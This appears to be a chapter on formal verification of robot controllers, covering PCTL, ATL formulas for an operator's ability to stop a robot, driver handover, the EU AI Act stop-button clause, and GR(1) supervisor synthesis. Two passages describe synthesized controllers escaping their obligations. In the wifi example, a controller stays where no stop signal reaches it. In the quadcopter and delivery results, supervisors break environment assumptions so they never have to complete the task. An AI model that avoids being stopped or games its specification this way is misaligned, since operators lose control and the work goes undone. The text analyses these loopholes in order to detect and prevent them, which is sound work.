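Katoen (2018) states the theorem in both directions in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. The robot's probability of success is below 1 if, before reaching the goal, it can enter a state from which the goal is unreachable. In a finite chain, whether the probability equals 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, so a program can check it by searching the graph backwards. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt also eventually succeeds with probability 1, but it needs a thousand attempts on average.

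The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Katoen's example is a random walk, which we can picture as a robot moving along an endless corridor. Suppose each step takes the robot away from its charger with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. If it starts one step away, its probability of ever reaching the charger is 1/2, even though it can always still get back.

The same thing can happen at a door that jams tighter with each attempt. Suppose the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The probability that every attempt fails is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

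### Probability bounds in PCTL

The three grades are too coarse for a robot that can break, because its plan is weak whether it usually succeeds or almost never does. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the quantifiers A and E with an operator P that has a probability bound. The formula P≥0.9[F room] is true in a state if the runs from that state reach the room with probability at least 0.9.

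The path formula in the brackets can have a step limit. For example, F≤3 room means that the robot reaches the room within three steps. P formulas can also contain other P formulas. P≥1[G P≥0.9[F room]] requires that, with probability 1, the chance of reaching the room never falls below 0.9. This is similar to AG EF room, but with a probability threshold. LTL can't express any of these probability requirements, because a single run doesn't have a probability of success.

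In a finite Markov chain, EF room is equivalent to P>0[F room], but P≥1[F room] is weaker than AF room, as the narrow doorway example shows.

Now suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.80, breaks the robot with probability 0.05 and changes nothing with probability 0.15. The robot retries until it succeeds or breaks.

| After | In the room | Broken | Still trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
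| 2 attempts | 0.920 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 3 attempts | 0.938 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| no limit | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0 |

The probability of success within three attempts is 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.15² × 0.80 = 0.938. For eventual success, call the probability x. The robot either succeeds at once or ends up back where it started, with the same chance x as before:

x = 0.80 + 0.15x, so x = 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.941

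Katoen's *Model Checking Meets Probability* uses the same method for larger chains, with one equation for each state from which the goal is reachable. The robot satisfies P≥0.94[F room] but not P≥0.95[F room]. Attempts after the third together add only about 0.003 to the probability, so an engineer who needs 0.95 has to make the robot break less often or succeed more often on each attempt.

Suppose a broken robot is rescued with probability 0.9. The robot breaks with probability 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 0.059, so it is rescued with probability about 0.053. It reaches the room or is rescued with probability 0.941 + 0.053 ≈ 0.994, so it satisfies P≥0.99[F(room ∨ rescued)].

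Even a robot that needs rescuing on every mission satisfies the LTL formula for "goal or rescued". In PCTL, the engineer can rule out such a robot by adding P≤0.06[F rescued], which requires the probability of rescue to be at most 6%.

If the rescuers also repair the robot and put it back in the hall, the equation becomes x = 0.80 + 0.15x + 0.05 × 0.9x. The robot itself then reaches the room with probability 0.80 / 0.805, again about 0.994.

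### A robot in a maze of corridors

In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) used PCTL to control a small wheeled robot in a maze with foam walls. The robot had a laser range finder and could follow a corridor, turn left, turn right or go straight on. These manoeuvres sometimes failed; for example, the robot could miss a right turn if the corridor on that side didn't show up in its laser readings. Radio tags on the floor told it which region it was in.

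The team modelled the robot as a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each action in each state and leaves the choice of action open. Their program takes a PCTL formula and looks for the policy with the highest probability of success. They labelled regions as safe, relatively safe (to be avoided if possible) or unsafe, and some regions held medical supplies. One formula was:

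Pmax=?[(safe ∨ relativelySafe) U destination1]

This asks for the policy most likely to reach destination 1 through safe or relatively safe regions only. The team compared the calculated probabilities with 500 simulated runs for each policy and, for two of the tasks, with 35 runs of the real robot:

| Task | Calculated | Simulated | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach destination 1 through safe regions, or relatively safe ones with medical supplies | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
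| Reach destination 1 through safe or relatively safe regions | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Reach destination 1, avoiding unsafe regions and places where the next region is likely to be only relatively safe | 0.152 | 0.118 | not tried |
| Reach destination 1 and then destination 2, with restrictions on both legs | 0.259 | 0.244 | not tried |

For the first two tasks, the calculated values are the best any policy can achieve in the model. A controller built from an LTL specification would have to succeed under every possible noise outcome, so synthesis would report both tasks as unrealizable. Engineers can also use PCTL to measure how much a restriction lowers the chance of success. For example, dropping the condition about medical supplies roughly triples that chance.

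Statistical tests found no significant difference between the real and simulated runs, but 35 runs are a weak test because eight successes in 35 are compatible with a true success rate from roughly 0.1 to 0.4.

The program found a policy in less than a tenth of a second, even for the formulas that needed the most computation. But when one P formula contains another, it may return a policy that isn't the best, or find none when one exists, because it doesn't check every policy that satisfies the inner formula, which would take too long.

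The study remains a standard reference. A 2026 survey by Tumova and colleagues concentrates on LTL and STL, but cites the study as its example of PCTL for robots with imprecise sensors or actuators.

### Where the probabilities come from

Lahijanian and colleagues estimated the probabilities by running 500 simulations of each manoeuvre in each state, which took about eight hours. The simulator reproduced the response times, control errors and laser noise measured on the real robot. They then picked four of the estimated distributions at random, measured them on the real robot, and again found no significant difference.

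Without estimates of the probabilities, an engineer can model the problem as a game against the environment. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments* takes this approach, but uses a Markov decision process when the probabilities are known.

Errors in a model's probabilities affect some conclusions more than others. In a finite Markov chain, the conclusion that the robot succeeds with probability 1 doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, as long as the model has the right transitions. A missing transition can matter a great deal. Suppose the engineer overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attempt breaks the robot. If 80% of attempts succeed, the robot still eventually succeeds about 99.9% of the time. If only 1% succeed, it breaks before succeeding about 9% of the time.

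The 0.941 probability of eventual success depends on the probabilities assumed for each attempt. If the risk of breaking is 0.10 per attempt instead of 0.05, and the chance of success is still 0.80, the probability of eventual success drops to 0.889. Errors of this size are easy to make. If an engineer sees five breakages in 100 test attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk is about 0.016 to 0.113, so the probability of eventual success could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.98.

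One response is to keep the uncertainty in the model. *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (Luna, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2015) uses a bounded-parameter Markov decision process, in which a transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

Ranges don't help if the attempts depend on each other in a way the model leaves out. Lahijanian and colleagues met a mild form of this problem because the result of a turn depended on which way the robot was facing, which in turn depended on where it had come from. They mostly solved it by defining each state as the previous region paired with the current one. They suspected that some remaining dependence on the past explained the small differences between the calculated and simulated results.

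At the doorway, the effect could be much larger. Suppose 15% of the doors in a building are locked, and at the others every attempt either succeeds or breaks the robot. First attempts can then have the same odds as in the example, 0.80 for success, 0.05 for breaking and 0.15 for staying in the hall. But a robot that is still in the hall after one attempt is facing a locked door and will never get through, so the chance of eventual success before the first attempt is 0.80, not 0.941. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to record second attempts, of which 80% succeed in the original model and none succeed in this building.

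## A driver or operator who must be able to step in

A robot that keeps trying a locked door needs someone to call it off. Its specification might say that an operator can always intervene, but that phrase could mean any of three things:

- Whenever there is danger, an intervention follows: G(danger → F intervene). This is an LTL formula.
- From every state the robot can reach, an intervention might still happen: AG EF intervene. This CTL formula has the same form as the requirement that the robot can always reach a given room.
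- From every state the robot can reach, the operator can bring about an intervention, whatever the robot does. This is a claim about the operator's ability, and no CTL* formula expresses it.

The simplest intervention is a stop. Four designs show how the three requirements come apart:

| Design | G(danger → F stopped) | AG EF stopped | Operator can always stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button: the operator decides whether the robot stops | No | Yes | Yes |
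| Request: the operator can ask, but the robot decides | No | Yes | No |
| Self-stopping: the robot stops if danger appears, and there is no button | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runaway: the robot never stops, and danger never appears | Yes | No | No |

The robot with the button violates the LTL formula because the operator may see the danger and do nothing. As with "goal or rescued", whether the robot satisfies the formula depends on a person its controller doesn't control. The self-stopping robot satisfies the formula, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to stop it for a reason it can't detect, such as a cable just laid across its path.

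### Two games with the same arrows

The button and request designs can share a transition system. In it, the robot repeatedly reaches a checkpoint, and each time it either stops for good or moves on.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| checkpoint | stopped, moving |
| moving | checkpoint |
| stopped | stopped |

At the checkpoint, the operator chooses the next state in the button game, and the robot chooses it in the request game. The other two states have only one outgoing arrow, so nobody has a choice there. Suppose some CTL* formula were true exactly where the operator can stop the robot.

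1. The truth of a CTL* formula depends only on the states, their labels and the arrows, none of which record who chose a step.
2. The two games have the same states, labels and arrows, so the formula has the same truth value at the checkpoint in both.
3. In the button game, the operator can stop the robot by choosing "stopped". In the request game, the robot can choose "moving" every time.
4. The formula therefore gives the wrong answer in one of the games.

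This also applies to LTL, because CTL* contains LTL. The missing information here is who picks the arrow. In Zhao's worlds of choice and chance, which also had identical arrows, it was which outcomes belonged to the same action.

### Alternating-time temporal logic

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced a logic whose quantifiers name the players who must be able to achieve something. They interpret its formulas on a game structure, which is a transition system with a list of players and a set of available moves for each player in each state. At every step each player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A player with nothing to decide has only one move.

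A strategy gives a player's next move after every finite sequence of states. For a set of players A, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if those players have strategies that make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other players do. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), each temporal operator must have its own quantifier directly in front of it, as in CTL. ATL* drops that restriction, as CTL* does. The quantifier means "on all paths" if A is empty and "on some path" if A contains every player.

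The requirement that the operator can always stop the robot is then:

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped

It is true in the button game and false in the request game.

Alur and colleagues say that CTL expresses "collaborative possibility" and that ATL adds "adversarial possibility". Their example is the protocol that kept memory consistent in the Gigamax multiprocessor. To verify that no processor could be permanently blocked from a memory cell, the engineers checked AG(EF read ∧ EF write). That formula is true even if a processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. For a processor a, the ATL version is AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), which guarantees that a can get access whatever the others do.

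Another of their examples is a railway crossing, where a train asks to enter and a controller grants, refuses or delays the request. Whenever the train is inside, the controller can force it out at the next step:

AG(inGate → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X outOfGate)

A train outside the gate cannot guarantee that it will eventually enter, because the controller can refuse every request. The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F inGate is therefore false there. Strong fairness makes it true, since a controller that receives requests infinitely often must then grant infinitely many. Weak fairness is not enough, because it only forbids the controller from ignoring a request that stays pending for ever, and the controller can comply by refusing each request promptly. Similarly, an operator who needs the robot's permission to take over cannot guarantee getting it if the robot can refuse every request.

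The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is true whenever the robot is going to stop anyway. A robot whose battery always runs flat within an hour satisfies AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped even if it has no stop button. For the crossing, Alur and colleagues write ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬grant, which means that the controller can bring about a grant and can also withhold it forever, so the outcome is the controller's decision. An engineer would rarely want the second half for a stop button, since a robot should be free to stop by itself. It works better to require that the operator can stop the robot within a few steps, because this excludes a robot that stops only when its battery runs flat.

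### When the operator and the robot act at once

Suppose the operator sends a stop signal on one of two radio channels while the robot listens to one of them, and the robot stops only if the channels match. The operator can't guarantee that the robot will stop at the next step, nor can the robot guarantee that it won't. Alur and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that a player may be unable to enforce an outcome even when the opponent can't prevent it. This can't happen if the players take turns. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) states more generally that in turn-based games, either a group of players can enforce an objective or the remaining players can enforce its opposite.

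An operator who picks the channel by tossing a coin reaches the robot with probability 1/2 on each attempt, and so eventually reaches it with probability 1. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is still false, because strategies in ATL are deterministic and, for any fixed sequence of channels, there is a run on which the robot always listens to the other one.

The order of moves within a step also matters. In another pair of games from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x while its environment sets y. Both games have the same runs, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the game where it sees the new value of x before it sets y. In the other game, it has to choose y at the same moment as the process chooses x. A designer who wants a dependable override therefore lets the operator's command take effect after the robot's in every step.

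ATL in its basic form also assumes that every player sees the whole state. A strategy might require the operator to press the button when a person steps behind the robot, but an operator who can't see behind the robot can't follow it. Alur and colleagues showed that when players have only partial information, checking ATL formulas is undecidable in general.

### Adding a label for whose turn it is

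One might object that the proof about the two games works only because the model leaves out who chooses. We can add an atomic proposition, opTurn, that is true in states where the operator picks the next step. It is true at the checkpoint in the button game and false there in the request game, so CTL can now distinguish them:

(opTurn ∧ EX stopped) ∨ (¬opTurn ∧ AX stopped)

In a turn-based model with these two players, this is equivalent to ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped. The formula holds if at least one successor satisfies "stopped" when it is the operator's turn, or if all successors do when it is the robot's turn.

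The same idea works for any fixed number of steps. Let C₀ be stopped, and let Cₖ₊₁ be:

stopped ∨ (opTurn ∧ EX Cₖ) ∨ (¬opTurn ∧ AX Cₖ)

Then C₅ is a CTL formula which means that the operator can stop the robot within five steps. But the formula grows with the number of steps, and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped sets no limit on that number. Alur and colleagues say that requirements like those for the railway crossing need unboundedly many alternations between "all paths" and "some path", so CTL* can't express them.

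A theorem in *Wreath Products of Forest Algebras, with Applications to Tree Logics* (Bojańczyk, Straubing and Walukiewicz, 2012) gives a proof for the labelled case, where labels show whose turn it is. The theorem concerns Boolean expressions drawn as trees, with "or" and "and" at the branching points and 0 or 1 at the leaves. Such a tree is also a game in which the operator chooses a branch at every "or", the robot chooses one at every "and", and the robot stops if they reach a 1. The expression has the value 1 exactly when the operator can force a stop, because "or" needs at least one branch with the value 1 and "and" needs all of its branches to have it.

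Bojańczyk and colleagues proved that no formula of the logic graded PDL is true of exactly the expressions with value 1. Hahn, Krebs and Straubing note in *Wreath Products of Distributive Forest Algebras* (2019) that PDL, the ungraded version, already contains CTL*. So no CTL* formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, even with the turns labelled.

The proof starts from the expression (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d). If someone fixes any one of the four letters, at either value, the other three can still make the expression 0 or 1. Repeatedly replacing each letter with a copy of the expression gives expressions whose value is still open after someone fixes any k letters. But a single path quantifier only tests whether paths of certain kinds exist or, in the graded logic, whether at least a fixed number of them exist. Fixing a limited number of letters settles all these tests, however large the expression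 is. The remaining letters can then change the value of the expression but not the truth of the formula, so the formula must sometimes be wrong. The longer part of the proof shows that nesting quantifiers doesn't help.

The theorem is about finite trees. It also holds for transition systems in which each leaf has an arrow back to itself, because a run that reaches a leaf repeats that leaf's label forever.

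None of this makes the requirement hard to check. For a turn-based model, a program needs only a small change to the marking procedure for AG EF kitchen:

1. Mark every state where the robot has stopped.
2. Mark each of the operator's states that has at least one arrow into a marked state.
3. Mark each of the robot's states whose arrows all lead into marked states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing more to mark.

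In the button game, this procedure marks the stopped state, then the checkpoint, then the moving state. In the request game, it marks only the stopped state, because the robot can still go from the checkpoint to the moving state, which is unmarked. The marks can serve as a proposition, canStop, as with canReach. *Bounded Game-Theoretic Semantics for Modal Mu-Calculus and Some Variants* (2020) treats the same problem, the alternating reachability game, in the modal mu-calculus, a logic that can express repeated marking in a single formula.

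Checking ATL takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Checking ATL* is as hard as synthesis from full LTL, because an ATL* formula can express that an LTL specification is realizable. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* identifies parts of ATL* that are easier to check because the players never need to remember the past.

CTL is enough in one common case, when the robot's program is finished and deterministic and only the operator has choices left. Every branch in the model is then a choice by the operator, so "some path exists" means "the operator can choose it", and AG EF stopped is the right formula. It is no longer right if the model includes anything else that can behave in more than one way, such as pedestrians or a radio link that can fail.

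### A button that works when someone presses it

Lamport's advice about possibility properties suggests an LTL alternative:

G(pressed → F stopped)

In synthesis, *pressed* is a sensor reading. If the specification makes no assumption about it, any controller that meets the requirement lets the operator stop the robot at any time, and the engineer does not need ATL.

This relies on the robot being unable to affect whether anyone can press the button. Suppose the stop signal travels over the wifi in the floor plan with the charger, hall and kitchen, where the wifi doesn't reach the kitchen. The robot starts in the kitchen and must keep returning there (GF kitchen), and a press freezes it in place permanently. If it ever goes into the hall, the operator can freeze it there and the task fails. The only controller that can guarantee the whole specification therefore keeps the robot in the kitchen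 forever, where nobody can stop it. This controller satisfies G(pressed → F stopped) because no press ever reaches the robot.

The engineer can remove the conflict by using GF(kitchen ∨ frozen), which excuses the robot from its task once it is frozen. This makes leaving the kitchen acceptable, but a controller that stays there still satisfies the specification. To rule out that controller, the engineer must add a separate requirement that the operator can always step in, written AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X pressed, or an LTL substitute for this particular building, such as G wifi with either the kitchen task dropped or the wifi extended.

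### A car that hands over to its driver

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) describes how to produce a controller when a specification is unrealizable. The controller drives until trouble becomes possible, then calls a human driver. The work started from a 2013 statement by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, about cars that drive themselves in some conditions and give the driver a comfortable amount of time to take over.

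Their design has an automatic controller, a human driver and an advisory controller, which sets a signal called auto. While auto is true, the car may drive itself. When auto becomes false, the driver should take over. The driver needs T steps to respond. Li and colleagues set four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | the decision to call the driver uses only what has happened so far, with no predictions |
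| Minimally intervening | the calls cost as little as possible, given how likely failure is and how long the human has to drive |
| Prescient | the call comes at least T steps before any unsafe state |
| Conditionally correct | the car avoids unsafe states until the call and for T − 1 steps after it |

For a fixed T, LTL can express the last two. With T = 2, for example, prescience includes G(XX unsafe → ¬auto). The proposition unsafe marks states from which the environment can force the car to violate its specification, either at the next move or by trapping it in a cycle where it never meets one of its goals. But a program has to solve a game to find those states before an LTL formula can refer to them.

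A controller can satisfy both criteria by calling the driver at the start of every journey, just as a robot can avoid every wet floor by never leaving its charger. The minimal intervention criterion rules out such a controller, but it isn't part of the LTL specification because it compares the costs of different controllers. The monitoring criterion, which limits the conditions the advisory controller may use, isn't part of the specification either.

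In their main example, car A has to follow car B on a two-lane road divided into ten squares. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. A and a third car, C, can move up to two squares per step, and B can move one. Besides forbidding crashes, the specification requires A to keep B in sight:

G(seesB → X seesB)

No controller can guarantee this, because C can drive up alongside and then block both A's view and its path.

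The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to synthesize a fully automatic controller. If one exists, no driver is needed.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to defeat every controller, and draw the graph of all the plays that follow it.
3. Find the unsafe states in this graph, and remove them together with every state fewer than T steps away from one.
4. Give each remaining arrow a cost, and find the cheapest set of arrows that separates the starting states from the removed part.
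5. Turn each arrow in that set into an assumption of the form G(a → ¬X b), which means that in situation a the environment doesn't make move b.
6. Synthesize the automatic controller under these assumptions, and add a monitor that sets auto to false as soon as the environment breaks one.

An arrow straight into an unsafe state has a penalty of 1, and other arrows have lower penalties. Their penalty rises with the distance to the nearest unsafe state, because an earlier handover means more driving for the human. It falls with the number of other moves available to the environment, because a hostile move is then less likely. This assumes that the other cars pick their moves at random with equal probability.

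In the road example with T = 1, A starts on square 4 behind B on square 6, with C on square 1 in the other lane. The algorithm produced three assumptions, each excluding one first move by B and C. One excludes B advancing to square 8 while C jumps to square 5. If they make that move, A calls its driver one step before it may lose sight of B.

One step is also the longest possible warning from this starting position. The method requires every unsafe state to be at least T steps from the start, and C can create the unsafe state with its first move. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a step lasted half a second, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would need T = 5.

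A smaller example in the same work shows a drawback of the monitoring criterion. The environment switches x on and off, and the specification assumes that x is off infinitely often, GF ¬x. The controller must switch y on infinitely often, but only while x is on. The environment can win by leaving x off forever. The algorithm finds assumptions that amount to "x never goes off after the start". Any environment that satisfies the original assumption violates this one, so the controller always ends up calling the human. The assumption GF x would have made the specification realizable without a human, but the algorithm looks only for safety assumptions because no monitor can detect a violation of a liveness assumption such as GF x.

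All three meanings of guaranteed intervention appear in this design. The driver can take control at any moment by pressing a pedal or a button, and the driver's commands then replace the automatic controller's. In ATL this is AG ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩X driverInControl. The car's wiring makes this true, not a formula in the specification. In work by Vasudevan and colleagues, the controller instead overrides the driver when it measures a high level of threat. Li and colleagues consider that unsafe because nobody can fully model the surroundings.

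Li and colleagues assume that the driver responds to a call, so an LTL formula such as G(¬auto → F driverInControl), with a deadline added, belongs among the assumptions. This assumption fails if the driver is asleep.

A driver who has taken control may also be unable to prevent a failure. Li and colleagues give the human the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller, and a counterstrategy defeats anyone limited to those. Within the model, then, the driver can't guarantee that B stays in sight either. Handing over helps because real drivers can see and do things that the model omits, and because the other cars are probably not trying to get in the way. Li and colleagues say little about returning control to the car. They suggest that it could watch for a state from which it can again meet its specification, and then offer to take over.

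### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4(e) says that the people overseeing such a system must be enabled to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page specifies "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system come to a halt in a safe state. The clause could mean:

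| Formula | What it would require |
|---|---|
| G(danger → F(halted ∧ safe)) | every danger leads to a safe halt |
| AG EF(halted ∧ safe) | a safe halt always remains possible, perhaps only if the system cooperates |
| AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F(halted ∧ safe) | the overseer can always bring about a safe halt |

The ability formula fits the wording best because the clause is about what people are enabled to do. If an overseer sees a danger and decides not to press the stop button, that doesn't show that the system lacks a stop button. A system that halts only when its own assessment matches the overseer's would hardly count as having a stop button, yet it satisfies AG EF(halted ∧ safe).

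The translation requires some choices that the clause leaves open. A drone above a crowd shouldn't cut its motors when someone presses the button, so it may have to fly to a landing place first. The ability formula allows this, but it also allows the drone to act dangerously on the way. If the drone has to stay safe throughout, the formula becomes AG(safe → ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(safe U (halted ∧ safe))). The clause also sets no time limit, and F would be satisfied however late the halt came. With a limit of n steps, the nested CTL formula with turn labels would be enough for a turn-based model.

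The formula is stricter than the law in one respect. It requires the overseer to succeed whatever else happens in the model, even if a fault cuts the wire to the button. No real button meets that standard, and Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. An engineer would have to state which faults the button must work despite.

The clause doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

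Many robots count as machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of Annex I where the full high-risk rules don't apply directly (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission has to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, so makers of factory robots can expect to find the stop-button rule there.

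## Quadcopter supervisors that meet their specification without finishing the task

A robot can meet its specification by making one of the specification's assumptions fail, for example by switching off its rescuers' beacon. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Realizability Is Not Enough* when they generated control programs for several robots, including a quadcopter that flies through gates. Some of the programs satisfied their specifications but could enter a cycle from which the robot could never complete its task.

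### Capabilities and their outcomes

These programs are supervisors. A supervisor activates a capability, such as planning a route or grasping an object, waits for it to report an outcome, and then chooses what to activate next. It doesn't steer the motors. The quadcopter's capabilities include planning a route through four gates, arming the motors, taking off, flying the route and landing. If planning fails, the supervisor should log the failure and end the mission. If the flight fails, the supervisor also has to land the quadcopter.

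Conner and colleagues' software turns a list of capabilities and a task into a GR(1) specification. A synthesis tool called slugs looks for a strategy, and the software converts that strategy into a state machine that the robot can run. In the specification, the supervisor controls a proposition for each activation, and the environment controls the propositions for outcomes. For flying the route, one of the assumptions is:

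G(fly → X(flown ∨ flyFailed))

Whenever the supervisor activates this capability, it receives a report of success or failure at the next step. A step lasts as long as the capability takes to run, so it might last a fraction of a second or a whole flight. Other assumptions rule out two reports at once and reports from a capability that the supervisor hasn't activated.

### Two ways to state that retries pay off

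The basic guarantee is GF goal. For most tasks, the goal is a flag called finished that stays true once the supervisor sets it. If the task needs a capability that can fail, no supervisor can guarantee GF goal, because the environment may report failure every time. Conner and colleagues compared two remedies, System-Goal and Fair-Outcome.

A small example shows how they differ. A robot's goal is to get from a hall through a doorway into a room. It has two capabilities: *try*, which reports either *in* or *failed*, and *log*, which always works. After a failed attempt, it must log the failure before doing anything else.

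System-Goal weakens the guarantee:

GF(goal ∨ (try ∧ X ¬in))

This means that, infinitely often, the robot is at its goal or an attempt fails. Equivalently, the robot must reach its goal if only finitely many attempts fail. The guarantee for the robot on the slippery floor, FG ¬skid → F goal, had the same form. If a robot has several capabilities that can fail, it can meet its specification without reaching its goal when any one of them fails infinitely often, even one the task doesn't need.

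Fair-Outcome keeps the original guarantee and adds an assumption instead:

GF(try → X in)

The formula is true if, infinitely often, the robot either isn't trying or is about to succeed. The engineer wants it to mean that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Because the robot isn't trying during logging steps, the environment can make every attempt fail and still satisfy the assumption, so the specification is unrealizable. If the robot could retry without logging, it could try at every step until it succeeded, and the assumption would force a success.

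The natural repair is a memory of unfinished attempts. A variable called pending becomes true when the robot tries the doorway and stays true until an attempt succeeds. The assumption becomes:

GF(pending → X in)

Logging between attempts no longer makes the formula true, and the specification becomes realizable. Unfortunately, the supervisor can now make the assumption fail:

| Supervisor | Meets the specification? | AG EF goal |
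|---|---|---|
| Tries, logs and retries until it succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Tries once and, if that fails, logs forever | Yes | No |
| Never tries, and logs forever | No | No |

Suppose the second supervisor's only attempt fails. `pending` then stays true forever, and the environment can't report a success because the supervisor never again activates `try`. This makes the assumption false, so the supervisor no longer has to reach the goal. The third supervisor never sets `pending`, so the assumption holds and the supervisor violates its guarantee. The specification accepts a robot that gives up after one failure but rejects one that never tries.

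Under System-Goal, only the first supervisor meets the specification. The fairness formula from the section on retrying, GF attempt → GF(attempt ∧ X room), also avoids the loophole. A robot that stops trying satisfies this assumption, so it still has to reach the room. But an implication between two GF formulas isn't in GR(1) form, so slugs can't use it as an assumption.

The loophole doesn't let a supervisor break its safety rules. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) explains that GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter implication than ordinary logic, under which the system may violate a safety guarantee only after the environment has violated an assumption. With ordinary implication, a controller could break a safety rule first to force the environment into a violation later. A quadcopter supervisor that abandons its mission must therefore still obey rules such as not flying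 before takeoff.

### Six comparisons

Conner and colleagues tested both remedies, with and without the memory, on six models from four domains:

- a coffee maker, in a basic version and one with failures
- a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers
- a simulated robot that delivers butter and bread to a dining table, in one version without doors and another in which it has to open the fridge and the pantry
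- the quadcopter

They also wrote each specification in two encodings. The one-hot encoding has a separate proposition for each capability, and the enumerated encoding gives each capability a number.

| Model | System-Goal | System-Goal with memory | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, basic | controller | controller | controller | controller |
| Coffee with failures | controller | controller | controller | controller |
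| Two rivers | controller | controller | unrealizable | controller |
| Delivery | controller | controller | unrealizable | trap |
| Delivery with doors | controller | controller* | unrealizable* | trap* |
| Quadcopter | controller | controller | controller | trap |

"Trap" means that slugs found a strategy containing a reachable cycle from which the goal was unreachable. An asterisk marks results for the enumerated encoding only, because the one-hot version didn't finish within ten hours. Only System-Goal without memory gave an executable controller for every model in both encodings.

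The basic coffee maker has no capabilities that can fail, so its four columns describe the same problem. Fair-Outcome without memory works for the other coffee maker because the supervisor can retry immediately, and for the quadcopter because aborting the mission also counts as reaching the goal. In the river and delivery models, the supervisor has to log failed moves, and the logging steps make the specification unrealizable, as in the doorway example.

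For the delivery robot without doors, Fair-Outcome with memory led to a trap in all 44 trials, which covered both encodings and 22 orders of declaring the variables. In one of the resulting strategies, the supervisor could enter a cycle of three states in which it kept activating the capability for putting an item down and never activated the one for moving, although a move was still pending. That strategy contained 12 such traps.

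The quadcopter's trap is odder because the goal is to finish or abort, and a supervisor in the trap can do neither. Conner and colleagues' software rejected the strategy before turning it into a state machine, so the quadcopter never flew with this supervisor.

They also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor retry pending attempts, which for the doorway would be GF(pending → try). In the delivery model, slugs produced the same strategy, with the same trap, because a supervisor that makes the assumption fail does not have to meet either the old guarantee or the new one.

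Synthesis time and memory use were not clear warning signs either. In the delivery model without doors, peak memory use for Fair-Outcome with memory was within 6% of that for plain System-Goal, and synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long. Time also depended heavily on the encoding. With doors, plain System-Goal took about seven hours in the one-hot encoding and four minutes in the enumerated one. That comparison used only one variable declaration order, and in a separate test of the enumerated version, the slowest order took 99 times as long as the fastest.

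### Looking for the loophole before synthesis

A specification is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to break an assumption. Conner and colleagues test this with a method by Maoz and Ringert, which reuses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm. The method removes all the robot's rules and replaces its goals with an impossible one, GF false, so a controller can win the resulting game only by making the assumptions fail. If it can win from at least one state reachable under the environment's rules, the specification is not well-separated.

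In the doorway example with memory, the robot wins by trying once and giving up if the attempt fails. Under System-Goal, it can't win, because that version has no assumption that something must eventually happen, and the environment can always obey the step-by-step rules about reports.

Every specification that led to a trap failed this test, but so did many that led to usable controllers. The test checks whether some controller could exploit the assumptions, so a specification can fail even if the controller that slugs returns doesn't exploit them. For example, Fair-Outcome with memory failed the test for the coffee maker with failures and for the river puzzle, although the resulting supervisors had no traps.

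All the generated delivery specifications failed, even those using System-Goal. The System-Goal versions failed because an assumption was worded to rule out any current state in which the robot carries two items. The test had removed the robot's rule against picking up a second item, so the robot could pick up two and leave the environment with no legal next step. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead, so the environment has to make the second grasp fail.

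For each of seven delivery specifications without doors, slugs produced the same strategy with both wordings. Five of the specifications became well-separated. The other two, which used Fair-Outcome with memory, still failed the test and led to traps.

The test can also be slow. For a handwritten specification of the delivery task with doors, it had not finished after 12 hours, while deciding realizability took about 65 minutes.

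### Auditing the controller after synthesis

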